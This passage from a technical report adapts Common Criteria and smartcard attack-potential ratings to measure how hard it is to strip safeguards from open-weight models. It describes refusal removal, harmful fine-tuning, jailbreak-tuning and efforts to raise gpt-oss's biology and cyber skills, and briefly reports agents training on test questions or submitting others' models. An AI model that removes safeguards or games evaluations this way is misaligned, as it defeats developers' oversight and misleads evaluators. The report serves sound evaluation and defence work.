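| Supplying a passage to a filtered model | 0* | 0* | 0* | 0* | Succeeded, if the criterion allows documents |
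| Fine-tuning a filtered model on biology text | 0 | 3* | 4 | 7* | Substantial resistance |
| Fine-tuning a filtered model with circuit breaking, then supplying a passage | 0* | 3* | 4* | 7* | Succeeded, if the criterion allows documents |
| Fine-tuning a model with circuit breaking alone on encyclopedia text | 0* | 3* | 4* | 7* | Succeeded |

Three attacks score 7. One needs nothing more specialised than an encyclopedia, and the other two need a collection of biology papers. This difference would matter a great deal to a developer, because a well-meaning user could carry out the encyclopedia attack by accident.

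These results also come from small models. The forum post says its author knows of no rigorous study of how tamper resistance changes with model size. The compute an attack takes is the compute per step multiplied by the number of steps. Each step takes more compute on a larger model, but nobody yet knows whether the number of steps would rise or fall.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

In Wallace and colleagues' study of gpt-oss, unlike the others, the developer attacked its own model with some of the best resources available. OpenAI's staff applied the company's most effective internal reinforcement learning methods to a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b. They had two goals, and the results differed greatly between them.

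The first was to stop the model from refusing unsafe requests. Further training rewarded answers that complied, and the refusal rate fell to near 0%. With minor adjustments to the settings, the model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

The second was to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety policy has a threshold called High capability, unrelated to the Common Criteria band of the same name. In biology, a model reaches this threshold if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged below the threshold.

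The modified model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit laboratory knowledge, one of OpenAI's four internal biology tests, and lower than o3 on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it averaged about the same as o3. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had built training data for that skill.

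The modified gpt-oss was generally slightly stronger in biology than the other open-weight models of mid-2025. It matched Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and was slightly better than DeepSeek R1 at spotting errors in procedures. On SecureBio's tests, it was about 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Its clearest lead was on a new test of laboratory troubleshooting, where the unmodified gpt-oss also led. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the competing models for harm, so the comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's advantage.

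Cybersecurity training achieved less. The modified model scored below o3 on every test where their scores could be distinguished. Its score on professional-level security puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Without hints, no model completed any task on five simulated computer networks. Other ways of drawing out the model's ability, such as having it choose among several possible next moves, added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. Most failures came from general problems, such as mismanaging time or abandoning a promising approach, which extra security training did little to correct.

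Wallace and colleagues say in the 2025 version of the paper that these findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In the abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, they say instead that the results led them to believe the net new harm from the release is limited.

#### Rating the removal of refusals

Removing refusals succeeded, so it gets a band. Scored as OpenAI performed it, the attack needs at least an expert (6 points) and bespoke equipment (7 points). That makes 13, which is Enhanced-Basic, even if the work took only a day. But a modifier could use another method. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier work that removed safeguards from open-weight models by ordinary fine-tuning, and the *TamperBench* results are consistent with that work. For a model as large as gpt-oss, a proficient person with rented GPUs could plausibly do it in a week. That scores 1*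 + 3* + 0 + 0 + 4* = 8*, which is Basic, so the 13 would overstate the model's resistance.

#### Rating the attempt to reach High capability

The attempt to raise gpt-oss's abilities did not make it more capable than o3 overall, so there is no sign that the model reached High capability. If success means reaching that threshold, the attack failed and gets no band. The effort involved still indicates how strong an attempt the model withstood.

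| Factor | Basis | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Not stated | 0 to 19 |
| Expertise | Experts in machine learning and in biology or cybersecurity | 8* |
| Knowledge | Internal data and methods, if an outsider could have managed without them | 0* |
| Opportunity | Public weights | 0 |
| Equipment | OpenAI's reinforcement learning infrastructure | 7 |
| Total | | 15* to 34* |

The paper doesn't state how long the experiment took, how many people took part, or how much compute they used. The seven-figure sum describes the adversary that OpenAI had in mind, and the paper doesn't state that OpenAI spent that much on the experiment.

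The duration of the work is therefore unknown, and it determines the band that a successful attack of the same effort would get. The next table shows the total for four durations under three assumptions about the team. Each total includes 7 points for bespoke equipment.

| Duration | One expert | Multiple experts | Multiple experts with sensitive internal knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 15, Moderate | 17, Moderate | 24, High |
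| One month | 17, Moderate | 19, Moderate | 26, Beyond High |
| Two months | 20, High | 22, High | 29, Beyond High |
| Three months | 23, High | 25, Beyond High | 32, Beyond High |

With multiple experts and only public knowledge, the total is 19 for one month, 22 for two and 25 for three, so the same staff, equipment and test results can fall in three different bands. The internal datasets matter about as much. If the work depended on them, one month is enough for a rating of Beyond High.

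OpenAI did not exploit this ambiguity, since it never used the table. A developer that did use it would benefit from a higher score, which makes the model look harder to break if the attack succeeds and as if it had withstood more if the attack fails. An evaluator should therefore award points for time only if the developer documents it. Under that rule, the gpt-oss attempt scores 15, the lowest score that its staff and equipment alone imply, and counts as evidence of resistance to one Moderate-level attempt. OpenAI could raise the score by publishing the project's dates.

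#### A different criterion, a different rating

A less demanding criterion than High capability would reverse the verdict. One internal biology test requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored 0% because it refused to answer, but after modification it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

If passing that baseline counted as success, the attack succeeded, and it might have required little effort. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding web browsing, and a modifier can do both without OpenAI's infrastructure. The same model could then be in the Basic band for answering such questions while having no successful attack on record for High capability.

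### The ratings side by side

| Safeguard or ability attacked | Outcome | Effort score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model | Harmful answers to 85% to 97% of requests | 3* | Basic |
| Knowledge suppressed with TAR | Best runs above 60% on the biology test | 7* | Basic |
| Biology knowledge filtered from training data, attacked by fine-tuning | Substantial resistance | 7* | None |
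| Filtered model with circuit breaking, attacked by fine-tuning and supplied passages | Defence failed | 7* | Basic, if the criterion allows documents |
| Refusals of gpt-oss | Near 0% in OpenAI's test | 8* | Basic |
| High capability for gpt-oss | No sign that it was reached | 15* or more | None |

The scores separate the first five jobs in the table, which a proficient person can do within about a week, from the last, which took a leading developer's staff and infrastructure. The gap is at least seven points, and it remains under any reasonable change to the assumed values. A reader who saw only "fine-tuned" or "tamper-resistant" in a developer's report could not tell which kind of effort was involved.

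The effort scores mostly don't distinguish between safeguards. TAR failed when researchers reran an attack, and filtering withstood a longer one, but both attacks score 7, so only the outcome column shows the difference. An older method that fails after 20 steps gets the same score as one that lasts 1,000, because both attacks take no more than a day. Researchers who spent years extending resistance from dozens of steps to thousands would see no change in their rating.

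The tenfold compute scale proposed earlier recovers only some of the differences in compute that the standard table hides. The five runs against TAR took roughly 70 GPU-hours in total and the attack on the filtered model took 34, so both are at level 1. The scale separates large budgets better. It puts a compute budget of $1 million at level 5, whereas the standard table rates it only three points above a pair of rented GPUs.

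Neither scale records the modifier's training data, which in these experiments ranged from encyclopedia text to expert biology data that OpenAI built for the purpose.

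## How the effort changes after the first successful modification

The ratings so far measure the effort of someone who starts from the weights the developer released. Anyone who later downloads that person's modified copy skips the work. The general Common Criteria table gives a single total, so it can't show this difference, but the smartcard version scores developing an attack separately from repeating it.

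### Scoring an attack in two phases

ENISA's smartcard rules divide an attack into identification and exploitation. Identification is the effort of creating the attack and demonstrating it on the product, and it produces a script with step-by-step instructions. Exploitation is the effort a different attacker needs to repeat the attack on another card by following the script. People who rely on certificates want to know how much effort each phase takes, because a script may end up on the internet.

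The evaluator scores each phase and adds the two totals. Evaluators often estimate the exploitation phase instead of carrying it out.

| Factor | Levels | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour / a day / a week / a month / over a month / over four months (only with supporting measurements) | 0 / 1 / 2 / 3 / 5 / 6 | 0 / 3 / 4 / 6 / 8 / 10 |
| Expertise | Layman / proficient / expert / multiple experts | 0 / 2 / 5 / 7 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 |
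| Knowledge of the target | Public / restricted / sensitive / critical / critical+ | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 / 9 | 0 / 2 / 3 / 5 / not practical |
| Access | Under 10 cards / under 30 / under 100 / over 100 | 0 / 1 / 2 / 3 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 |
| Equipment | None / standard / specialised / bespoke / multiple bespoke | 0 / 1 / 3 / 5 / 7 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 / 8 |
| Open samples | Not required / restricted / sensitive / critical | 0 / 2 / 5 / 9 | Not applicable |

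Only a few individuals know Critical+ information, and it almost never leaves the developer. Open samples are special cards on which an evaluator can run test software or bypass some protections. Using one adds points to the attack rating because a real attacker would have to steal it or get it from an insider.

The smartcard bands name the strongest attacker the card resists, whereas the general bands used earlier name the attacker needed to break the product.

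| Identification plus exploitation | The card resists attackers up to |
|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | No rating |
| 16 to 20 | Basic |
| 21 to 24 | Enhanced-Basic |
| 25 to 30 | Moderate |
| 31 and over | High |

ENISA issued this version in February 2025 as a draft awaiting adoption into EU law. O'Donoghue (2026) gives the same bands in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*. O'Donoghue chairs a group of attack specialists at GlobalPlatform, an industry association for secure devices.

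One of ENISA's examples is an attack that shines a laser on an exposed chip to make it skip a security check.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | One week to a month: 3 | Under a week: 4 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 2 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access | Under 10 cards: 0 | Under 10 cards: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
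| Subtotal | 8 | 10 |

The total is 18, so the chip resists Basic attackers.

### From cards to copies

In this example the second attacker scores more points than the first, despite having the script, because they still need another card, a laser bench and several days. In a harder variant, the manufacturer has glued the chip to a second one, which raises the total by six points to 24. Four of those six points are for exploitation, because each new attacker has to separate the chips again.

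If preparing an attack takes *I* hours and each repetition takes *X* hours, reaching *n* targets takes

*I* + *nX* hours.

Suppose *I* is 300 hours and *X* is 30 hours. Attacking 100 cards then takes 3,300 hours. A model might also take 300 hours to modify, but each further user only has to download a file and start a program. If that takes each user an hour, equipping 100 users takes 400 hours in all, and the modifier still spends only 300 of them.

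The smartcard rules cover a similar case. Some cards share a secret master key, and an attacker who extracts it can include it in the script for repeating the attack. ENISA then gives no points for exploitation. Altered weights resemble a master key because they are the result of the attack, not just instructions for repeating it. O'Donoghue notes that many other devices have individual keys, so extracting one key breaks only one device, unless someone finds an easy way to recover the rest.

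Under the master-key rule, a modification earns points only for identification. With public weights and public knowledge, the most it can score is

6 (time) + 7 (expertise) + 7 (equipment) = 20.

A model that only such an attack could defeat would therefore resist attackers of at most Basic attack potential. The general table gives the most demanding modification 36 points, which is Beyond High. The ratings differ because the smartcard scheme assigns many of its points to repeating the attack.

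The master-key rule fits better than scoring the downloader's effort literally, because a model shouldn't get a better rating for having a file that is slow to download. If an evaluator did score that effort literally, an ordinary computer would add 2 points and a download lasting several hours would add another 3, which would raise the maximum to 25 and put the model in the Moderate band.

Identification still matters, because everyone faces the full effort of finding a working modification until somebody succeeds and publishes the result. For models, it would be clearer to report the identification and exploitation scores separately, since the first applies to whoever finds the modification and the second to people who repeat it later.

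### One willing publisher

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that users with few resources don't have to perform difficult modifications themselves. A professional team can remove the safeguards and publish a version that ordinary users download and run.

Once someone publishes a modified model, the effort everyone else needs falls from that of the easiest working modification to that of finding and running a copy. A safeguard then protects against unskilled users only if nobody willing to publish can defeat it. A developer should therefore base the assumed attacker effort on the most capable person willing to publish, rather than on a typical malicious user.

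The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that many users lack the skill to remove safeguards. This may offer little protection if someone who has the skill publishes the modified model, copies remain available and other people can run them.

### Who publishes altered models

Many people publish models with refusals removed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, for versions whose makers had deliberately removed safeguards. It found 3,471 such models, published from at least 1,055 accounts between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other people had made 8,164 compressed copies of them, an average of 2.4 per model. Compression stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer.

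These figures are approximate. 10a Labs counted pages on the site, not distinct sets of weights, and it used a language model to classify them but didn't check a sample by hand. Models with labels such as "uncensored" may also still refuse some requests. Earlier research that 10a Labs cites found that such models complied with 74% of unsafe requests.

Other evidence suggests that popular models rarely escape modification. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel) reports hundreds of altered versions of gpt-oss since its release. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), a study of refusal removal by weight editing, found that altered copies of nine of the ten models it examined were already public. Its author then published five altered versions of the tenth for research. People can therefore publish altered models without intending harm, which makes it more likely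 that someone is willing to do so.

Attackers may be less willing to share expensive modifications. ENISA calls full sharing between attackers a worst-case assumption, and notes that it may not hold when rival criminal organisations seek profit. A group that had spent $1 million making a model better at cyberattacks would lose its advantage by publishing the weights, and might attract attention. The figures from 10a Labs cover the removal of safeguards, so they don't show whether anyone publishes costly new capabilities. The argument is strong for removing refusals, but it is largely untested for the capabilities that would take the most effort to add.

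### Hosting and takedown

Taking down the original page has limited effect once others have copied the model. 10a Labs describes one account that published 936 compressed copies and later disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. 10a Labs says copies persist elsewhere but does not say how many.

Platforms could affect more copies by acting against a few large redistributors than by pursuing each modifier. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies, while 61% of the people who made original altered models published only one. Acting against large redistributors might also affect legitimate users, because some of these accounts mostly repackage ordinary models.

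*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* put the five altered versions behind a form that approves every request automatically. The form records who asked but, as the paper acknowledges, does not limit who can obtain the weights. Licences have a similar weakness. The paper withheld altered versions of one Google model because its terms forbid attempts to get around safety filters, but other people had already published altered versions of that model.

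The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* treats distribution platforms as one of the main places where access can still be controlled after release. Removing an altered model from a platform can make it harder for a casual user to find, which raises *D*. But removal can't bring *D* back up to *E* while people with private copies are willing to share them.

### Running the largest models

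A downloaded model is useful only to someone who can run it. According to the framework, the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors.

The size of a model's file roughly indicates the hardware it needs. A model with *N* parameters stored at *q* bits each takes up *N* × *q* ÷ 8 bytes. At four bits, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 4 gigabytes, which many home computers can hold. A model with a trillion parameters needs 500 gigabytes, or at least seven GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Renting a server with eight H100s would cost about $22 an hour at the October 2026 price of $2.74 per GPU.

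That is far less than the cost of a large training run, but it is still an obstacle for someone with no technical skill. In the smartcard table, a proficient user with specialised equipment would score 2 + 4 = 6 for exploitation, before any points for time. The master-key rule would not reflect this difficulty, so an evaluator should depart from it when the altered model is very large.

According to 10a Labs, 41% of the published entries it found for altered models had between 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, a range that suits laptops and home GPUs. The number of new applications using altered models on the software-sharing site GitHub rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. This growth began before the supply of altered models surged, and it accelerated from mid-2025, when ready-to-run packages were becoming easier to get. 10a Labs concludes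 that ease of deployment matters more to application developers than the number of altered models.

A hosted service can let other people use a modified model with no GPUs and almost no skill. One company in the same study had commissioned an altered model and sold access to an uncensored one for $0.20 per million input tokens. But such a service has an operator, so some of the controls lost when a developer releases weights can return.

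### Published tools and cheaper computing

The effort needed for the first modification also falls over time. According to 10a Labs, removing refusals before November 2025 required working knowledge of how a model represents information internally. Then a programmer published a free tool that does it with a single command.

People had published about 89 original altered models a month over the previous 22 months. In the next four and a half months they published about 338 a month, and the number of accounts producing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. The tool accounted for 54% of the output in early 2026. If that share held throughout, other methods produced about 155 models a month, still more than the earlier 89, so the tool explains much of the increase but probably not all of it.

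In the general table, such a tool can lower the expertise for removing refusals from proficient to layman. The attack on the small Llama model rated earlier would then fall from 3 points to 0. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), on which ENISA based its own guidance, has a formal rule for this kind of change. Once the certification authorities judge an attack "mature", evaluators no longer count points for the time or expertise that went into developing it. No comparable body exists to decide when an attack on open-weight models is mature.

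ENISA expects to revise its tables as computers become more powerful and tools become cheaper. Suppose a modification needs 1,000 GPUs to finish in a month, and each year's chips are 40% faster than the last. Three years later, about 364 new chips would be enough (1,000 ÷ 1.4³). Under the equipment levels proposed earlier, where bespoke starts above 500 GPUs, the score would fall from 7 to 4. The decline may not be steady, since H100 rental prices rose in the summer of 2026.

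### Agents that do the engineering

AI agents can reduce the need for engineering skill. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, search the web and act on the results over many steps. The best public measurements of agents training other models are in *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026).

Each agent received a small base model, a target test, internet access and one H100 GPU for ten hours. A base model has learned from large amounts of text but has not had the later training that makes it a useful assistant. The researchers supplied no training data or starter code, so the agent had to find data, write the training program and correct its own mistakes. The experiment used four base models, with 1.7 billion to 4 billion parameters, and seven tests covering subjects such as mathematics, programming and health advice.

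*TrainExplorer* (2026) later used the same benchmark to test newer models and a system of several cooperating agents. The scores below are weighted averages across the seven tests.

| Who did the training | Score |
|---|---|
| Nobody (base models) | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, released September 2025 | 9.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, released November 2025 | 17.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% |
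| TrainExplorer, running on GLM-5.2 | 39.0% |
| The base models' own developers | 51.1% |

The low starting score makes the early gains look larger than they were. Base models often fail because they answer in the wrong format, and showing them a few worked examples raised their score to 18.1% without any training. GPT-5.6 Sol and TrainExplorer scored well above that. The comparison also leaves out the strongest models of late 2026, so it probably understates what agents can now do.

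Agents do best on narrow goals, which modifiers often have. One agent raised a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model's score to 89% on a test of using software tools, while Google's own general-purpose version scored 67%. In another run, Claude Opus 4.5 improved the same base model's score on a programming test from 0% to 37.3%. That run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 for the agent, plus up to about $30 for the GPU.

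*AutoTrainess* (2026) found that smaller agent models, such as one with 35 billion parameters, performed poorly at this work. Its system gives an agent structured tools that incorporate human expertise in training models. In *TrainExplorer*'s comparison, those tools raised GPT-5.4's score from 19.0% to 26.9%. Expert knowledge built into software can therefore substitute for some skill in both the agent and its user.

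None of these tests asked an agent to remove a safeguard or add a dangerous ability. The target models were small, each agent had one GPU, and every test provided a clear score to improve. A modifier trying to add an ability in biology might have no such score, and running a large cluster brings problems that don't arise on one GPU. The results are good evidence that agents can do routine fine-tuning but only weak evidence that they can replace the team in OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment.

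### Equipment or expertise

The standard table doesn't specify where an agent belongs. An agent is software, so it could count as equipment, but it also supplies the skill that the expertise factor is supposed to measure. O'Donoghue's slides instead list agentic AI as a new topic under time.

The attack potential band can depend on whether the evaluator counts an AI agent as equipment or as an expert. Suppose a modification takes an expert two months with rented GPUs, which scores 7 + 6 + 4 = 17 for time, expertise and equipment. With an agent, a proficient person can do it in a month. If the evaluator counts the agent as equipment that anyone can get, the score is 4 + 3 + 4 = 11, which is Enhanced-Basic. If the agent counts as an expert, the score is 4 + 6 + 4 = 14, which is Moderate.

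Counting an agent as equipment rather than expertise seems better, because the rating should measure what an attacker has to obtain, and skill that anyone can rent for a few dollars is no longer scarce. Under ENISA's price guide, equipment costing up to €10,000 is standard, and a few hours of an agent's work costs much less. An agent that only a developer's staff can use would be bespoke, because its distribution is restricted. If modifiers have to build a complex agent system themselves, the evaluator could follow ENISA's approach to specialised software and score the system either as bespoke equipment or through time and expertise, but not both.

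The expertise factor would then cover only the skill the person still needs. Some skill is likely to remain necessary, because an agent's modification can appear successful but be worthless, and a layman might not notice. Rank and colleagues caught agents training on the test questions and submitting models that someone else had already trained.

An agent's provider may also refuse to help with harmful modifications, so a modifier who can afford the agent may still be unable to use it. This obstacle is weaker for agents built on open-weight models, because someone who runs an agent from downloaded weights has no provider to stop the work. TrainExplorer's best results used Z.AI's GLM-5.2, and Z.AI has published the weights of the later GLM-5.3. An evaluator should therefore name the agent and version it considered and explain why a modifier could use it for the task.

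### Reassessment and dated ratings

Makers of other products can respond when an attack becomes easier. According to ENISA, issuers normally replace a generation of smartcards after three to five years, and may change system-wide keys about as often. O'Donoghue contrasts smartcards, which are often hard to update, with connected devices that regularly receive patches. Common Criteria certificates also expire, and a laboratory can reassess a product against newer attacks before the certification authority renews the certificate.

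A laboratory can also reassess an open-weight model, but this does not change copies already in circulation, and a malicious modifier has good reason to ignore a corrected version. A developer that later decides the model poses an unacceptable risk has to rely on measures outside the model, such as controls on hosting platforms. The new rating can still inform those measures and the decision whether to release the next model.

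An old rating remains useful if it has a date. Since the weights stay the same, an attack that worked in 2026 will still work in 2030, usually with better tools. The effort required can occasionally rise, for example if GPU rental becomes more expensive or a provider withdraws a useful agent, but over several years it is likely to fall. A dated score is therefore a rough upper limit on the model's present resistance. A High rating becomes less reliable each year, though a Basic rating will probably stay correct.

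The separate factor scores show what could make a high rating out of date:

- Points for expertise may disappear when someone publishes a tool or a better agent.
- Points for equipment depend on the price and speed of computing.
- Points for knowledge last only while the developer's information stays secret.
- Points for time are likely to last longest if they come from training steps that have to run in order, though a more efficient method could shorten that work too.

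If the evaluator recorded the tools, agents and prices behind a score, a reader can recalculate it when one of them changes. Once someone has published a working modified copy, most users only need to obtain and run it, so the reader should look at the effort that takes instead of the identification score.

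## What testing can establish, and whether evaluators would agree

Every rating so far starts from an attack that someone has already worked out. A developer who claims that a model resists modification also has to argue that no easier attack exists, and the evidence is usually a set of tests in which evaluators failed to find one.

### From failed attacks to a claim of resistance

The argument has three premises:

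1. Evaluators tried to modify the model with a budget *B*.
2. Their attacks were as good as any that a modifier could manage with *B*.
3. None of the attacks met the success criterion.

If all three are true, no modifier with budget *B* can succeed, which is what the developer claims.

If an evaluator defeats a safeguard with an attack worth 17 points, the easiest working attack scores 17 or less. If a 17-point attack fails, the easiest working attack could still score less than 17, because a different attack worth 3 points might work. Test scores also set a limit in only one direction. If *C*(*b*) is again the highest score that a modifier with budget *b* can get from the model, a test can show that *C*(*b*) is at least 40, but the developer needs to show that it is below the danger threshold *T*.

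Failed tests still count as evidence. Their weight depends on the chance, *d*, that the evaluators would have found a working attack within the budget if there was one. Suppose they think beforehand that such an attack is as likely to exist as not. After failing to find one, they should put the probability that it exists at

(1 − *d*) ÷ (2 − *d*).

The probability drops from 50% to 9% for a strong team with a *d* of 0.9, but only to 41% for a weak team with a *d* of 0.3. The second premise is in effect that *d* is close to 1, which the failed tests alone can't establish.

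Checking the first premise involves more than comparing total spending, because a budget has several parts. A team that spends $1 million on computing in two weeks has not tested what an expert could do with the same money in six months. Spending all the money on one method also leaves the other methods untested. A single $100,000 training run uses as much money as a hundred $1,000 attacks but gives little evidence about whether any of those attacks would work. Evaluators can support this premise by recording the hours, computing and data they put into each attack.

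The third premise depends on measurement, including automated judges, which can miss a success or report a false one. Hossain and colleagues graded their results with two versions of the judge StrongREJECT, which scores answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful). The first uses a general-purpose model to apply written criteria, and the second is a smaller model trained to reproduce those scores. After malicious tampering, Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 with the first judge and 0.62 with the second. If the passing score were 0.7, the average result would count as a success under the first judge and a failure under the second.

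### How Common Criteria supports the second premise

Common Criteria can't guarantee that evaluators are as good as attackers, but it makes this more likely in several ways. One is that evaluators search more widely at higher levels of vulnerability analysis, from public reports of weaknesses at AVA_VAN.1 to a methodical study of design documents at AVA_VAN.5. The documents partly make up for the evaluators' lack of time, since the developer can tell them in a day what an outsider might need months to work out.

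Breadth of testing matters because attackers often avoid the part of a product that its designers protected most carefully. In *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, Breier and Hou (2026) examined ten published attacks on car components. Seven involved a mechanism for debugging, programming, starting, diagnosing or updating the component, and only four included an attack on a cryptographic computation. An evaluator who had spent the whole budget on the cryptography would have missed the six attacks that didn't target it.

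Common Criteria schemes also check the laboratories. Andrukiewicz and Krawiec (2025), in *The Proactive Face of Cybersecurity*, describe how laboratories are approved under the European Union's scheme, from the viewpoint of a Polish laboratory. A national accreditation body first confirms that a laboratory meets certain international standards. Accreditation is enough for evaluations at the "substantial" level of assurance. For the "high" level, a national cybersecurity authority must also authorise the laboratory, which must show that it can develop and carry out penetration tests of a specified attack potential. The Polish laboratory opened in 2019 and gained accreditation in 2021. Its plan for authorisation included completing at least one software evaluation at AVA_VAN.4 or above.

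Andrukiewicz and Krawiec found that, even with accreditation, there was a general lack of rules on protecting the product, its documents and the results during an evaluation, so their laboratory adopted a separate information security standard. A laboratory that tests open-weight models might hold hazardous training data and dangerous modified weights, and leaking them could do more harm than the release being assessed.

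Shared lists of attacks give evaluators a common starting point, and a laboratory that had never tried one of the listed attacks would have to explain why. For hardware devices with security boxes, Andrukiewicz and Krawiec list categories of attack that include removing sensors, aiming a laser at a chip, measuring power consumption and recording the sound of a keyboard. Expert groups for smartcards follow new attacks and revise the guidance on rating them.

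Andrukiewicz and Krawiec, however, found no commonly recognised source of attack methods for software. Their laboratory was evaluating a program that authorises remote electronic signatures, which had to be assessed at AVA_VAN.5. It had to devise its own tests and prove that they were demanding enough, which it did by calculating an attack potential of 29 for one of them. This is useful evidence for the first premise because it documents the effort. It is weaker evidence for the second, because a demanding test may just be inefficient, and a buyer can't infer from a 29-point test that the laboratory also looked for a 12-point attack.

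### Equivalents for models

Evaluating open-weight models is more like evaluating software than evaluating smartcards. Evaluators have some of the tools they would need but few of the institutions.

| Support in Common Criteria | Equivalent for models | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Wider search at higher levels | More kinds of modification, with more settings tried for each | Research toolkits, mainly for refusals |
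| Design documents | Records of the training data, the safeguards and the developer's own failed attacks | Whatever each developer chooses to share |
| Authorised laboratories | Laboratories that have shown they can defeat known safeguards | Apparently no scheme |
| Maintained attack lists | A dated list of modification methods and the effort each takes | No responsible body |

*TamperBench*, by Hossain and colleagues, is the nearest thing to a shared attack list. It addresses the inconsistency of earlier research, in which each team chose its own attacks, assumptions about attackers and measures of success. Hossain and colleagues compare how four published defences were evaluated on six tests of safety or general ability. One test was used for two of the defences, and the other five were each used for only one. They also cite Casper and colleagues' observation that defence papers often report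 resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, whereas the best defences resisted several hundred when other researchers tried to break them.

*TamperBench* applies the same nine attacks to every model. Two imitate a well-meaning user who fine-tunes on harmless data, six fine-tune the model for harm in different ways, and one disturbs the model's internal calculations while it runs, without changing the weights. The software tried 40 combinations of training settings for each pairing of the 21 models and nine attacks, a total of 7,560 trials. For each pairing, Hossain and colleagues kept the most harmful result that stayed within their 10% limit on lost general ability.

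The highest StrongREJECT score was above 0.74 for every model, and between 0.86 and 0.90 for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with no added defence. The most effective attack overall was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply with requests written in a manipulative style. It averaged 0.84, compared with 0.82 for ordinary harmful fine-tuning, and was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models. An evaluator who used only this attack would have missed the strongest one on up to seven models, though the difference in scores may have been small.

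Smaller runs showed no sign that larger models resist harmful fine-tuning better. With 30 trials, harmful fine-tuning on only 64 examples brought a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 0.86 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter versions.

#### Weak attacks and strong ones

One experiment shows that an argument from failed attacks can be badly wrong. Hossain and colleagues adjusted the settings of two defences to resist a weak attack of at most 64 training steps on data that was only 2% harmful. Against that attack, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength fine-tuning, neither defence got the score below 0.82 on any of the three models tested.

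An evaluator who knew only the weak attack would have reported excellent resistance. That would have been accurate for the weak attack but would have overstated the model's resistance to modifiers, who can train for longer and use more harmful data at little extra cost.

*TamperBench* has limits of the same kind. Its published results cover safeguards based on refusal, not missing knowledge, and most of the models have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Forty trials can also miss a working combination of settings. If a fraction *p* of the possible combinations works and the trials are random, the chance of missing all of them is

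(1 − *p*)⁴⁰.

If 40 trials used randomly chosen settings, the chance that all of them would fail is 13% if one combination in twenty works and 67% if one in a hundred does. The software should do better than chance because it uses earlier results to choose later settings. But it can't find a method outside the nine it searches, however many trials it runs.

Developers can also use a public list to prepare for the tests. If they train their safeguards against all nine attacks in *TamperBench*, as TAR's makers prepared for one kind of fine-tuning, good results will be weaker evidence that the safeguards can resist other attacks. Evaluators would therefore need some attacks that the developer has not seen, as well as the shared list.

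#### Checking the evaluators

A certification authority could estimate *d* by giving each laboratory several models whose safeguards other researchers have already defeated, withholding the published method, and counting how many models' safeguards the laboratory defeats within a set budget. The second premise would be better supported for a laboratory that succeeded on nine out of ten models than for one that succeeded on three. The models would have to be unfamiliar to the laboratory, because otherwise it could look up the published method.

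Two laboratories could also attack the same model separately to estimate how many working attacks remain undiscovered. If one finds six and the other finds five, with three in common, a standard estimate of the total is 6 × 5 ÷ 3 = 10. Together they have found eight, so about two remain. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from repeated trapping. Laboratories that rely on the same public tools will tend to find the same attacks, which makes the estimate too low.

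Such exercises cost money, and Casper and colleagues point out that tampering tests are especially hard to run at scale because fine-tuning uses so much computing. They add that evaluators also face many different designs and a constant supply of new models, and they call for shared infrastructure that balances efficiency with thoroughness.

### Models with little or no test evidence

Paskov and colleagues argue that existing evaluation practices mostly suit closed models and neglect risks specific to open weights. They propose four practices for open-weight models, which they call proportional evaluation. They reviewed 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026, and found that one fulfilled all four practices and most fulfilled none.

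The review counts the practices developers followed and doesn't measure how their models performed, so a model family may be hard to modify even if its developer followed none of them. But a developer that hasn't tested for modification can't cite failed attacks as evidence of resistance, and an evaluator has to decide how to rate the model without that evidence.

Breier and Hou propose a rule for the same problem in cars. If an attack could do serious damage, an engineer gives a component no credit for its own resistance until the required evidence exists. If nobody has published an attack on that type of component, the engineer uses default values that assume someone is repeating a known attack on an unprotected one. Depending on the stakes, the engineer needs either a summary of an evaluation from the supplier or a third party ("documented" evidence) or access to test results for hardware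 and software representative of what is sold ("demonstrated" evidence).

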